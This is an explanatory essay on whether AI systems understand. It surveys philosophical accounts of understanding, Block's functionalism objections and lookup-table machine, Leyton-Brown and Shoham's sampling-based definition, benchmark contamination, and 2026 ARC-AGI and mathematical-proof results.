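# Strict or lenient criteria for saying that an AI system understands

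## What is being claimed when a system is said to understand

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists ask whether artificial systems understand anything, and what a system would have to be or do to understand. People who accept the same measurements of a system often disagree about whether it understands, because they apply different criteria. A strict criterion is one that only humans, or systems that work as humans do, can meet. A lenient (or functional) criterion concerns only what a system can do or how its internal states function, whatever it is made of.

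*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a 2022 survey of active researchers in natural language processing. The survey asked whether they agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 people who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so although models have improved a great deal since then, better scores alone do not persuade someone who thinks that text is the wrong material to learn from.

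Most of the present argument concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers tune those numbers by training the program to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in vast amounts of text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that developers then train the model further to follow instructions, to give the kind of answer that human raters prefer and, in reasoning models, to write out intermediate steps before answering. Nobody writes the rules by which the finished model turns a question into an answer, so people have to find out afterwards what it can do and how. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known correct answers, give a score for what it can do. Interpretability researchers study how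 the model does it. They train probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from the network's internal activity. They also look for features, which are directions in that activity that correspond to a property or thing, and for circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out an identifiable computation.

### How understanding differs from knowing facts

Knowledge can come easily and one piece at a time. Someone who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing why or when it will stop. Understanding seems to take more work and to take in more at once, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). Even understanding a spilled cup of coffee means connecting the spill with something else, such as the knee that jostled the table. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example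 of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook and so knows a lot but understands very little. It is much harder to imagine a person who understands a lot but knows hardly anything.

The verb "understand" takes several kinds of object. John understands that he has to meet Harold at two o'clock, an investigator understands why the house burned down, and a columnist understands politics. Claims about AI systems are mostly of the third kind, where the object is a subject matter such as English, anxiety or the law. Philosophers call this objectual understanding. The philosopher Stephen Grimm suggests thinking of the object as a system or structure with interdependent parts, and of understanding it as grasping how those parts depend on one another.

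"Grasp" and "see" are metaphors that philosophers have often left unexplained. One account, from James Woodward, ties them to the ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how a change in one part will or will not affect the others. Alison Hills gives a more detailed list of the abilities involved in understanding why something is so. Suppose q is the reason for p. On her account, a person who understands why p can follow someone else's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion p from q, and give q as the explanation when told p. She can also do the last two for a similar fact p′ and its reason q′, which a memorised answer would not enable her to do. In Hills's moral example, I may accept on your word that it is right to give to charity because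 we owe help to the very needy, and still have only a dim sense of how that reason bears on the conclusion.

Some philosophers doubt that these abilities set understanding apart. Emily Sullivan points out that plain knowledge needs something like them too. For me to know that a traffic light is red, it must be true that I would have got the colour right had it been green. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities "especially unspecial", since scientists exercise them whenever they test one explanation against another. Christoph Kelp goes further and imagines a passive being that knows everything, including which propositions follow from which, but never draws an inference. If that being understands everything, then understanding cannot require the exercise of any ability. Defenders of the ability view can deny that the being understands everything, and Kelp's case gives them no independent reason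 to accept that it does. The disagreement over whether understanding lies in what someone has or in what they can do is almost the same when the subject is a machine.

Understanding also comes in degrees. One person understands evolution better than another by having more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones. Catherine Elgin's example is a seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes. This belief is central to the child's view and strictly speaking false, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor, but the child still grasps something that a person who denies evolution does not. Jonathan Kvanvig disagrees, because he allows false beliefs about peripheral parts of a subject but not about central ones. *Explicating objectual understanding* proposes one necessary condition, that the person commits herself sufficiently to a theory of the subject, and three scales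 for the degree of understanding: how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how well justified her commitment is. We can say outright that she understands once she passes some threshold on those scales. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot understands chemistry may therefore agree about its position on every scale and disagree only about the threshold.

Henk de Regt concludes that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. Conspiracy theories give some people a strong feeling of understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they don't. First-person reports are even weaker evidence in the case of machines. When asked in February 2026 whether it understands the text it generates, ChatGPT said no, it predicts patterns. Defays (2026), in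 *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, reports this answer but discounts it, because introspection is unreliable even in people and because developers train such systems to avoid ascribing consciousness or agency to themselves. If ChatGPT had said yes, that answer would have called for the same caution.

### The system, the target and the relation between them

The most systematic attempt to organize claims about machine understanding is *Machine understanding* (2026), by Chen, Grimm and colleagues. It rewrites every such claim as an answer to the question "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is what S supposedly understands. The paper aims to make people say which account of understanding they are using, and does not defend one of its own.

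They distinguish four levels at which a speaker can specify S, the system said to understand. A base system is a whole class of techniques, as in "Do language models understand language?" A trained system is one model after training, such as GPT-4, with its internal numbers fixed. An embedded system is a trained system with access to something else while it runs, such as the internet, a calculator, or a person who supplies helpful instructions. A distributed system is the model, tools and person taken together, and it may understand something that no part of it understands. Each level has a human parallel. One can ask whether humans as a species understand language, whether the graduates of a certain institute understand English, whether those graduates understand logic when they have pencil and paper, and whether the scientific community understands consciousness.

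Many bad arguments treat evidence about one level as evidence about another. If one trained model fails a test, that is poor evidence that language models as a class cannot pass it, and if a model passes with a person coaching it, the credit may belong to the pair. Commercial products make the levels harder to tell apart, since what looks like a single model may send different questions to different models. The question of who S is also comes up outside the debate about machines. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. De Toffoli and Duede then objected, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that such proofs give people no insight. The S in their complaint is the community of human mathematicians, so it leaves open whether the AI system understands the proof.

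The target of understanding, T, has to be specified just as carefully. "Language" could mean word meanings or English syntax, and a system might do well with one and badly with the other. The target can also affect what kind of understanding is in question, since understanding a programming language may differ in kind from understanding a person.

Chen and colleagues sort existing views of the relation between S and T into two core accounts. On a model-based account, understanding consists in having certain representations, algorithms or other internal properties. On an ability-based account, it consists in performance or a pattern of behaviour. Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on language are a precursor of the ability-based account: a person understands the word "bottle" if she can use it appropriately in different contexts, whatever is in her head. The standard difficulty for the model-based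 account is that having the right internal properties does not seem to be enough. Suppose that research found Newton's law of gravitation somehow encoded in a man's brain, but he misapplied it whenever it came up. Few people would say that he understood it. The standard difficulty for the ability-based account is justifying the step from a finite number of observed successes to a general ability, and examining the system's internal properties is one of the few ways to do so. Some philosophers combine the two accounts for reasons like these.

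Either account can add one or both of two further requirements. One is about history, and says that the system must have acquired its model or ability through the right kind of connection with the target. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. A second Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who says it understands only the first Alex is relying on history, because nothing else differs. Philosophers have also disagreed about whether history matters to human understanding. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia miraculously turns every falsehood in an inaccurate history book about the Comanche into a truth. He thinks the reader ends up understanding the subject, but Duncan Pritchard and others reply that nobody can come to understand the world by that kind of luck.

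The other possible addition is experience. Stephen Turner observes that a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is is not commenting on semantics. Chen and colleagues suspect that in such cases experience is a route to understanding rather than part of it. Perhaps nobody can build an adequate inner model of love without having been in love, but the understanding would still consist in the model.

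That last distinction recurs throughout the subject. A fact is constitutive of understanding if it is part of what understanding is, and evidential if it is only a sign of understanding. Different readers can treat the same test score as either.

The framework comes with a five-step procedure. Take the claim that a therapy chatbot understands anxiety:

1. Specify S. It could be the trained model alone, or the model together with its notes from the patient's earlier sessions.
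2. Specify T. Anxiety as a clinical condition and the anxiety of one particular patient are different targets.
3. Choose the account. Does the claim concern internal properties, performance or both, and does it carry a requirement about history or experience?
4. Compare the evidence with the claim. A high score on a benchmark about anxiety bears directly on an ability-based claim about the clinical condition, gives only indirect support to a model-based one, and tells us little about the individual patient. If the evidence is narrower than the claim, S or T has to shrink.
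5. Make the claim, or deny it.

Most of the work is in step four, after which people often have to start again. Without step three, they can argue indefinitely. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists with different kinds of evidence about this target. Dr M has found internal layers that correspond to key features of anxiety, Dr A has excellent benchmark results, Dr E has the system's training history, and Dr P has a theory of what the system does or does not experience. Each could accept the others' findings and still dispute the conclusion, and whether a clinic may use the chatbot could depend on which scientist its managers listen to.

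### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

The paper's clearest worked example compares two systems that take a number of seconds as input and output the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP is a lookup table. Somebody recorded how far an object fell in one second, two seconds and so on, and the system returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes the distance d from Newtonian physics, using the formula d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. This gives 19.6 metres for two seconds and 44.1 metres for three.

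On one test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the inputs correctly and EQUATION answers 76% correctly. The table does better because the formula ignores air resistance, which makes a real object fall a little less far than the formula predicts. The recorded measurements include that effect.

Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply, and Dr Decode concludes that EQUATION does. They agree about both scores and about how both systems work, so running the same test again could not settle their disagreement. Dr Benchmark thinks the score is at least part of what understanding is, so the system with the higher score understands more deeply. Dr Decode thinks a score is only indirect evidence of what is inside a system. In this case Dr Decode can examine the inside directly, and EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains a list.

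The two core accounts only partly match the two scientists' positions, though. A model-based account supports Dr Decode. An ability-based account supports Dr Benchmark only if the scores of 83% and 76% are the performance that counts. The table has no entry for two and a half seconds, so LOOK-UP can't answer a question about that time, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. Anyone who counts success on new cases as part of the ability will prefer EQUATION, however it works inside. LOOK-UP's 83% also depended partly on which questions the test included. With more times ending in half a second, LOOK-UP would have scored lower without itself changing.

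The philosophers' what-if question supports the same conclusion, with a complication. An example is how far the object would fall on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. The formula gives the answer once g is reduced, whereas a table of measurements made on Earth does not. But EQUATION takes only seconds as input, so a person has to change g. Whether to credit the right answer to EQUATION alone or to EQUATION and the person together depends on how one specifies S.

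Under a requirement about history, LOOK-UP can even have the stronger claim to understanding. If its entries are real measurements, they connect it directly with falling objects, friction included. That might support a claim that it understands something narrow, such as how far such objects fall in ordinary air, but it would not support a claim that it understands gravity or Newton's laws. The example doesn't specify EQUATION's history, and people may disagree simply because they assume different ones. A requirement of experience doesn't readily distinguish the two systems.

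Lookup tables have long been the standard example of success without understanding. Ned Block described a machine that would converse intelligently using one, and John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions, relies on a similar suspicion. LOOK-UP is more useful for most purposes because everything about it is visible and people still disagree about it.

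### Strictness is not a single dial

The criteria people use for understanding differ in kind, so they do not all fall on a single scale from lenient to strict.

| Requirement | What a system must have | Something that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | A brain, or living tissue much like one | Any computer |
| Consciousness | Subjective experience | A thermostat, on most views |
| Bodily contact with the world | Senses and movements that connect it with the target | A language model whose only input is text |
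| Human method | The procedure that people use | A chess program that searches millions of positions |
| Human pattern of error | Mistakes where people make them and not elsewhere | A calculator that never forgets to carry |
| General internal structure | Internal states, in any material, that capture how the parts of the target depend on one another | LOOK-UP |
| Performance alone | Right answers over a suitable range of cases | A student who freezes in every exam |

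Arguments against machine understanding often draw on several rows at once. Mitchell and Krakauer, who survey both sides, give the example of the word "tickle". People know what it means because they have bodies that others can tickle, while a language model can only relate the word to other words. This argument requires bodily contact and perhaps consciousness too. Mitchell and Krakauer also describe human understanding as using compact causal models that need little data, in contrast to enormous collections of statistical correlations. Anyone who makes that description a requirement is asking for the human method. The two also treat the unpredictable errors of older AI systems, such as face recognition and machine translation programs, as key signs that those systems did not understand, which is an argument from the pattern of error. Keller and Eisenmann object to arguments of that last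 type. They argue that inferring the complete absence of a capacity from failures on particular tasks assumes that cognitive capacities are all or nothing, when they vary by degree even among people.

A person or machine can meet some of these requirements without meeting others. A robot with cameras and hands has bodily contact with strawberries but no biology. The student who memorised the textbook has a human brain, a body, consciousness and a human way of making mistakes, so she meets every strict requirement about what she is. But she lacks general internal structure, which a machine could in principle have. A strict criterion is therefore not necessarily harder to meet. It restricts who can pass, and a person may pass it while understanding nothing of the subject. Consciousness and bodily contact fit the division into strict and lenient rather awkwardly, because an octopus presumably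 has both. They work as strict criteria when the critic means their human forms.

Each requirement can also be constitutive (part of what understanding is) or evidential (a sign of whether it is present). Someone who says "It is only silicon" may mean that understanding consists partly in the activity of living tissue. Or they may mean that silicon is a sign that something else is missing, most likely consciousness, in which case their real requirement belongs in a different row of the table. People who point to strange errors nearly always mean them as evidence, since hardly anyone thinks that understanding consists in making human mistakes, so the reply is to ask how good that evidence is.

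### Chauvinism and liberalism

The best-known argument that no criterion of this sort will be correct predates language models. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block directed it at theories of mind in general, but mainly at functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, defined by its typical causes, its effects on behaviour, and its interactions with other mental states. The rival view that each type of mental state is a type of brain state seems to imply that creatures with brains unlike ours cannot share our beliefs and sensations, however similar their behaviour and internal organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism, the theory appealed to many philosophers because it seemed less prejudiced in favour of our own species.

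Block calls a theory chauvinist if it withholds mental properties from systems that have them, and liberal if it ascribes them to systems that do not. To illustrate chauvinism, he imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, read their novels, and argue with them in both planets' philosophy journals. Psychologists from the two planets then find that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. The two species differ in how much they store rather than compute, and in whether they reason from few axioms with many rules or from many axioms with few rules. Block says it would be absurd, at least on many ways of filling in the story, to conclude that Martians do not think or enjoy anything. The example counts directly against any criterion that requires human biology or human methods.

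Block gives several examples of liberalism. The simplest is a toy theory that defines pain as the state that skin damage causes, and that in turn causes a cry of "ouch" and a second state, worry, which wrinkles the brow. A machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two internal states that fit this description would be easy to build, and it would feel no pain. A functionalist will reply that a serious theory contains far more detail. Block therefore supposes that somebody writes down the complete functional organisation of a human being. A billion people, the population of China at the time, then carry it out for an hour, using two-way radios and connected to an artificial body, with each person performing one trivial step. Block asks whether this system could have a mind. In a third case, a rich man manipulates the economy of Bolivia until its credits and debits have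 the same pattern of causes and effects as his own mental states. Block takes it as given that the Bolivian economy would have no mental states, and uses the case against versions of functionalism that don't restrict what counts as an input or an output.

He claims that every repair drives the theory from one fault into the other. If the theory defines inputs and outputs in terms of arms, legs, eyes and neurons, it excludes possible creatures that have none of them. If it describes them more loosely, it attributes a mind to Bolivia. He does not present this as a proof, but he thinks it shifts the burden to those who believe that a criterion in between exists. A universal psychology that covered minds of every kind would solve the problem, but he saw no way of telling whether such a science is possible.

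How much of this applies to understanding depends on what one takes understanding to be. The case of the billion people is persuasive mainly because it is doubtful that the assembly feels anything. Block concedes that a simulation that copied human information processing closely enough would share whatever states psychology deals with, so the case casts no doubt on information-processing theories of cognitive states. If understanding English is a cognitive state that involves no particular experience, the case is a weak objection to a criterion that requires the right internal processing. The objection is stronger for someone who thinks that understanding has to feel like something.

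Another principle in Block's paper bears more directly on language models. Block argues that if the only reason to think a system has a mind is that somebody built it to match us, then differences between its inner workings and ours are reasons for doubt. The principle does not apply to the Martians, since nobody designed them to resemble people. It is harder to set aside for a language model, because training consists largely of adjusting the model until its output matches what people have written. Humanlike text from a language model is therefore weaker evidence of a humanlike state than the same text from a Martian would be. But the principle applies only where matching us is the sole reason for the attribution. A system that solves problems no person had solved, or whose internal structure researchers can examine directly, offers other kinds of reasons.

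## Whether good performance is enough

By the most lenient criterion, understanding a subject just means performing well on it. The best-known ancestor of this criterion is the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell. Turing was writing about thinking, but as Chen and colleagues note, anyone who holds that understanding consists in passing such a test has an ability-based account of understanding.

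The Turing test is lenient about what the machine is made of but rather strict about how it behaves. A machine that instantly multiplied two twelve-digit numbers would reveal that it wasn't human, so to pass, it would have to answer slowly and sometimes get the answer wrong. Many later versions still question the machine but don't require it to imitate a human. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, say that a model "functionally understands" a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. By this definition, chess programs understand chess, since they beat every human player. The definition ignores how the program works, but most people who understand chess would not meet it.

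Philosophers who hold ability accounts of human understanding disagree about which performances count. Most of the abilities on Alison Hills's list involve following or giving explanations. Sven Delarivière and Bart Van Kerkhove also treat abilities as the mark of understanding. Other philosophers emphasise making predictions, solving problems, recognising instances, or choosing between rival explanations. A weather model that forecasts rain accurately but cannot explain anything would therefore count as understanding on an account based on prediction, but not on Hills's.

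An advantage of all these accounts is that they match how people judge understanding. A teacher finds out whether a pupil understands fractions by setting problems, without examining the pupil's brain.

### Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition

In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) turn this practice into a mathematical definition. They answer critics who object that language models lack semantics by asking whether a mapping from words to any database of facts would supply it. They also complain that people who say understanding requires a "world model" merely assert it. They appeal to the pragmatist philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a concept has no content beyond the practical effects we expect from the thing. On this view, if two systems would answer every question equally well, it makes no sense to say that only one of them understands.

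A domain, in their sense, has four parts:

- a set of questions, Q;
- a probability distribution over Q, which fixes how likely each question is to come up;
- a set of possible answers, including "I don't know";
- a scoring function, which gives each answer to each question a score between 0 and 1.

In this framework, a ridiculous answer is one that scores 0. "I don't know" may be ridiculous in reply to "What is 1 + 1?", but it is an excellent answer to the question of whether P = NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). The distribution over questions matters as much as the questions themselves, because "arithmetic" means something different for a tenth-grader than for a professional mathematician. The question set, Q, should also include natural rephrasings of each question, so that a system can't pass by fitting one wording.

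A system understands the domain if it meets two conditions. Its average score, with each question weighted by its given probability, must be at least the passing grade, for instance 0.7. Its probability of giving a ridiculous answer must also not exceed a much lower limit, r. One way to set r is to require a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer. Then (1 − r)^100 = 0.95, so r is about 0.0005, or one answer in 2,000.

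The second condition is important because a high average can hide a ridiculous answer. A doctor who diagnosed 99 patients brilliantly and told the hundredth to drink bleach would still have an excellent average. Leyton-Brown and Shoham don't require that ridiculous answers never occur, partly because no finite test could establish that, and partly because people who understand a subject occasionally lapse too.

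Nobody can ask every question in an interesting domain, so the tester has to take a random sample and accept high confidence rather than certainty. The simplest case is a system that makes no errors on the sample. If its true error rate is r, its chance of answering all n independently chosen questions correctly is (1 − r)^n. With r at 1% and n at 300, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So after 300 correct answers and no errors, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1% (the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%).

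For an average score they use a more general result, the Chernoff bound. Let x be the average score in the sample and y a candidate for the true average. The distance between them is

d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

With n questions and a tolerated failure probability δ, the tester keeps every y for which d(x, y) is at most ln(1/δ)/n. The smallest such y is the lower bound on the true average, and the largest is the upper bound. With δ at 5%, the results look like this:

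| Questions asked | Lower bound on the true average, if the sample average is 0.9 | Upper bound on the rate of ridiculous answers, if none occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.811 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.852 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.03% |

A hundred questions are plenty to show that a system with a sample average of 0.9 clears a passing grade of 0.7. Showing that ridiculous answers are rare takes many more. To show that they make up fewer than one in 2,000, a system must answer nearly 6,000 questions without giving one. If it gives three in 10,000, the true rate could still be above that limit. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 1,000 questions as a rule of thumb for testing the average and 10,000 for testing ridiculousness. No school could set an exam that long. A machine could take one, but marking it at ten dollars an answer would cost $100,000 for each new version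 of the model.

These bounds hold only for questions that come from the same distribution as the sample. If a system adds three-digit numbers correctly three hundred times, we can't infer from the bounds how well it adds thirty-digit numbers. A system can also have a low overall error rate but always fail on one kind of question. Suppose that one in 500 questions put to a medical chatbot concerns a certain dangerous drug combination, and that the chatbot gets every such question wrong. A random test of 300 questions has a 55% chance of containing none of them. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also worry that testers may leave out some questions because they are too obvious for anyone to think of asking. They suspect that a system without that background knowledge would eventually fail on harder questions too, but they are not sure.

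### Why an explanation can replace many answers

If a pupil says that she multiplies 23 by 17 by adding 23 × 10 and 23 × 7, the teacher learns that she can get 391 and also how she would do thousands of multiplications that she hasn't been asked to do. This is why Leyton-Brown and Shoham say that "an explanation is worth a thousand questions". In their account, an explanation is valuable because it names a procedure that applies to many other questions in the domain.

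They also calculate how much this helps. In their example, half the domain is multiplication and half is literature. Once the system has given its procedure for multiplication, the tester can check the procedure and ask all the remaining questions about literature. Each of those questions then narrows the bound on the average score as much as four questions from the whole domain would, and the bound on ridiculous answers as much as two would.

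The saving assumes that the system really used the procedure it described and would apply it reliably wherever it fits. Both assumptions are doubtful for a language model that explains itself in ordinary prose, since language models sometimes state a rule correctly and then misapply it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham reproduce a conversation with ChatGPT from November 2023 about three events. B took place during A, and C began later than A but finished earlier than B. The user asked whether B or C had begun first, which the information doesn't settle. ChatGPT reasoned that C must have started after B because it ended before B, and gave the order as B, C, A, although A has to come first. When the user asked whether it was sure, it changed the order to A, C, B. It explained both answers fluently. Leyton-Brown and Shoham therefore count only unambiguous procedures, such as an equation, a reference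 to a specific table, or a computer program. A program is the best case, because if a computer runs it to produce this answer, it will produce the others too.

This is in some tension with their pragmatism. They say that looking inside a system adds nothing to what its answers show, yet the first assumption is about what happened inside. They can reply that they need only a prediction about further answers, and that the explanation is evidence for the prediction rather than part of what understanding is. That seems right, but by saying it they concede that internal evidence is useful even to someone who thinks understanding consists wholly in performance.

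They concluded in 2024 that, by this definition, language models understood only very narrow domains, such as the names of capital cities, because the models gave ridiculous answers too often in larger ones. The definition doesn't rule out machine understanding, and since the finding applied to the models of the time, judging current ones requires a new sample. The definition also covers only question answering. It was never meant to capture other kinds of understanding, such as that of a dog that obeys a command or a friend who responds to grief with an embrace.

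### Block's lookup-table machine

The main objection to any criterion of this kind comes from Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised much the same objection to the Turing test in 1956. Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Imagine that programmers have written a sensible reply to everything an interrogator could type first, then to everything the interrogator could type next, and so on until the hour is up. When a message arrives, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would talk sensibly about any subject for an hour just by searching a list. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence, although its behaviour is as good as a person's. He claims only that this kind of internal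 process doesn't produce intelligence, not that just one kind does.

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose, conservatively, that a speaker has 1,000 choices for each word. A message of 20 words then has 1,000^20, or 10^60, possible forms. Even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, 10^36 would remain, and programmers who wrote a billion entries a second would need about two billion times the age of the universe. Adding a second message of the same length would square the original number, giving 10^120 possible forms.

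Goldstein and Stanovsky offer a different reply. They imagine a chatbot that succeeds on every test anyone will ever devise, and argue that it could not be a lookup table. Language allows infinitely many texts and any real machine stores finitely many, so the table would fail on some text. The argument works if the test can be any length, but Block's machine only has to pass a test of fixed length. The people Goldstein and Stanovsky compare the chatbot with have limits too, since nobody can follow a sentence that takes two hundred years to read. A finite table that covered everything a person could get through in a lifetime would never fail where people succeed, but it would be too large to build.

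Whether the table's size is a good enough answer depends on how performance is supposed to relate to understanding. If understanding simply is good performance, the mere possibility of the table is a problem, because the definition also applies to machines that nobody will ever build and implies that Block's machine would understand everything it talked about. Similarly, defining immunity to measles as never catching measles would be wrong even if everybody on Earth met the virus every year, because a person alone on an island could satisfy the definition without being immune.

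A defender of the definition can accept that consequence. Peirce's principle, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham use it, seems to commit them to accepting it. This is not absurd, because our intuitions about a machine larger than the Earth may not be very reliable. Alternatively, a defender can require the system to achieve its performance with a feasible amount of storage, which excludes the table. But how much a system stores is a fact about its internal workings, so the criterion would no longer concern performance alone.

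Block's machine is much less of a problem for someone who treats performance as evidence of understanding, because no existing system can be a table of conversations. Large language models have at most around 10^12 or 10^13 adjustable numbers, while the table would need 10^60 entries. A model that converses well for an hour on any subject must therefore be working out most of its replies from something much more compact than a list of them. Researchers have also seen small networks switch during training from memorising examples to computing by a rule. A large model may not use general rules throughout, though, since a big collection of heuristics, or shortcuts that each work in many cases, would also take up much less room than the table.

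### Tests that a system can memorise

A benchmark, by contrast, may have only a few thousand questions, and a table of them with their answers fits easily on a phone. If test questions appear on the internet, they may end up in a language model's training data, and the model may later answer them correctly from memory. Researchers call such a test contaminated. The sampling bounds then no longer apply, because they assume that the sampled questions were not used to make the system. The score is accurate for those questions but may be far too high for others from the same domain. Chen and colleagues note that even top models are fitted too closely to popular benchmarks and struggle when the questions change slightly.

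They connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. The law can apply even when no questions have leaked. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each of which is wrong 1% of the time, and tests each on 300 fresh questions. Each version has a 4.9% chance of answering every question correctly, but the chance that at least one of the 20 will do so is 63%. The developer may well publish only the perfect score.

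Researchers have often responded to high scores by moving to another test. Goldstein and Stanovsky trace this pattern from chess to Go and then to natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The makers of a leading dataset for that task called it fundamental to understanding language, but few people kept developing models for it once models had nearly perfect scores. Critics call this moving the goalposts. The complaint is fair against anyone who had said that success on the task was the same as understanding, but much weaker against someone who treated success as evidence of understanding and then found that a program could do well by some narrow method.

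### The record in late 2026

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are among the most determined attempts to prevent success from memory. François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the series, and the ARC Prize Foundation maintains it. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, at least two members of the public with no training solved each task. Between two and ten people attempted each one, and no one person had to solve them all, so the result is weaker than it may sound.

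Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and models from Google and Anthropic were within about two points of it. These tests can't rule out every leak, because the puzzles have to be sent to the developers' servers. ARC Prize's yearly competition is better protected, because entries run offline on puzzles that the entrants never see. The winning score there rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

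ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player must work out the controls, rules and aim without instructions. At launch, the best score among the leading models was 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a second setup, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% in the same two setups, according to Faisal.

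The same model can gain 30 points or more from a change in the surrounding software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different setups. Claims about the bare model and claims about the model with its memory aids are about different systems. The setup with preserved reasoning is arguably closer to what a human player has, since people don't forget their train of thought after every move. But even on the standard setup, scores rose from 0.50% to 70.3% in about eight months.

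The number of actions is more informative than the score. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This is a fairly demanding comparison because it leaves out everyone who gave up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the setup with preserved reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected machines to keep needing far more trial and error than people. Astra's notes also recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact code of its own. In a separate test that let it write programs, it built route-finding software for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

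*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose method is easier to inspect. It uses a freely available language model and has no internet access. In the games, it tries short batches of actions to test a guess about the rules, then writes the confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files that it consults later. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without any training on the test games. This method is not retrieval of stored answers, whether or not it counts as understanding.

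These results show that current systems can solve problems whose answers they haven't seen. They are also strong evidence that Astra, at least, doesn't succeed by blind trial and error. They don't show that every good score on such puzzles reflects a broad ability. Faisal mentions a tiny model, with 76 million adjustable numbers and no training beyond the task, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, close to what the best commercial model had achieved a year earlier. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence.

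Mathematics gives another kind of evidence, because no system can have memorised the solution to an open problem. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The conjecture says that in any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts, some collection of loops passes along every link exactly twice. An even more famous case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude. Blind search is as implausible an explanation for these proofs as a lookup table is for conversation, since the number of possible proofs grows as fast as the number of possible conversations. Something has to direct the search towards the few promising lines of argument.

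Leyton-Brown and Shoham anticipated such a case. They credit the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with the remark that someone who settled whether P = NP would need no further evidence of understanding the theory of computing. They suggest that when all the questions in a domain are open problems, understanding might be judged by the best answer instead of the average. By that standard, these proofs support a claim to understand the relevant part of mathematics. A long proof also resembles the explicit explanations that Leyton-Brown and Shoham value more than single answers, because it contains hundreds of steps that have to be right and that others can check.

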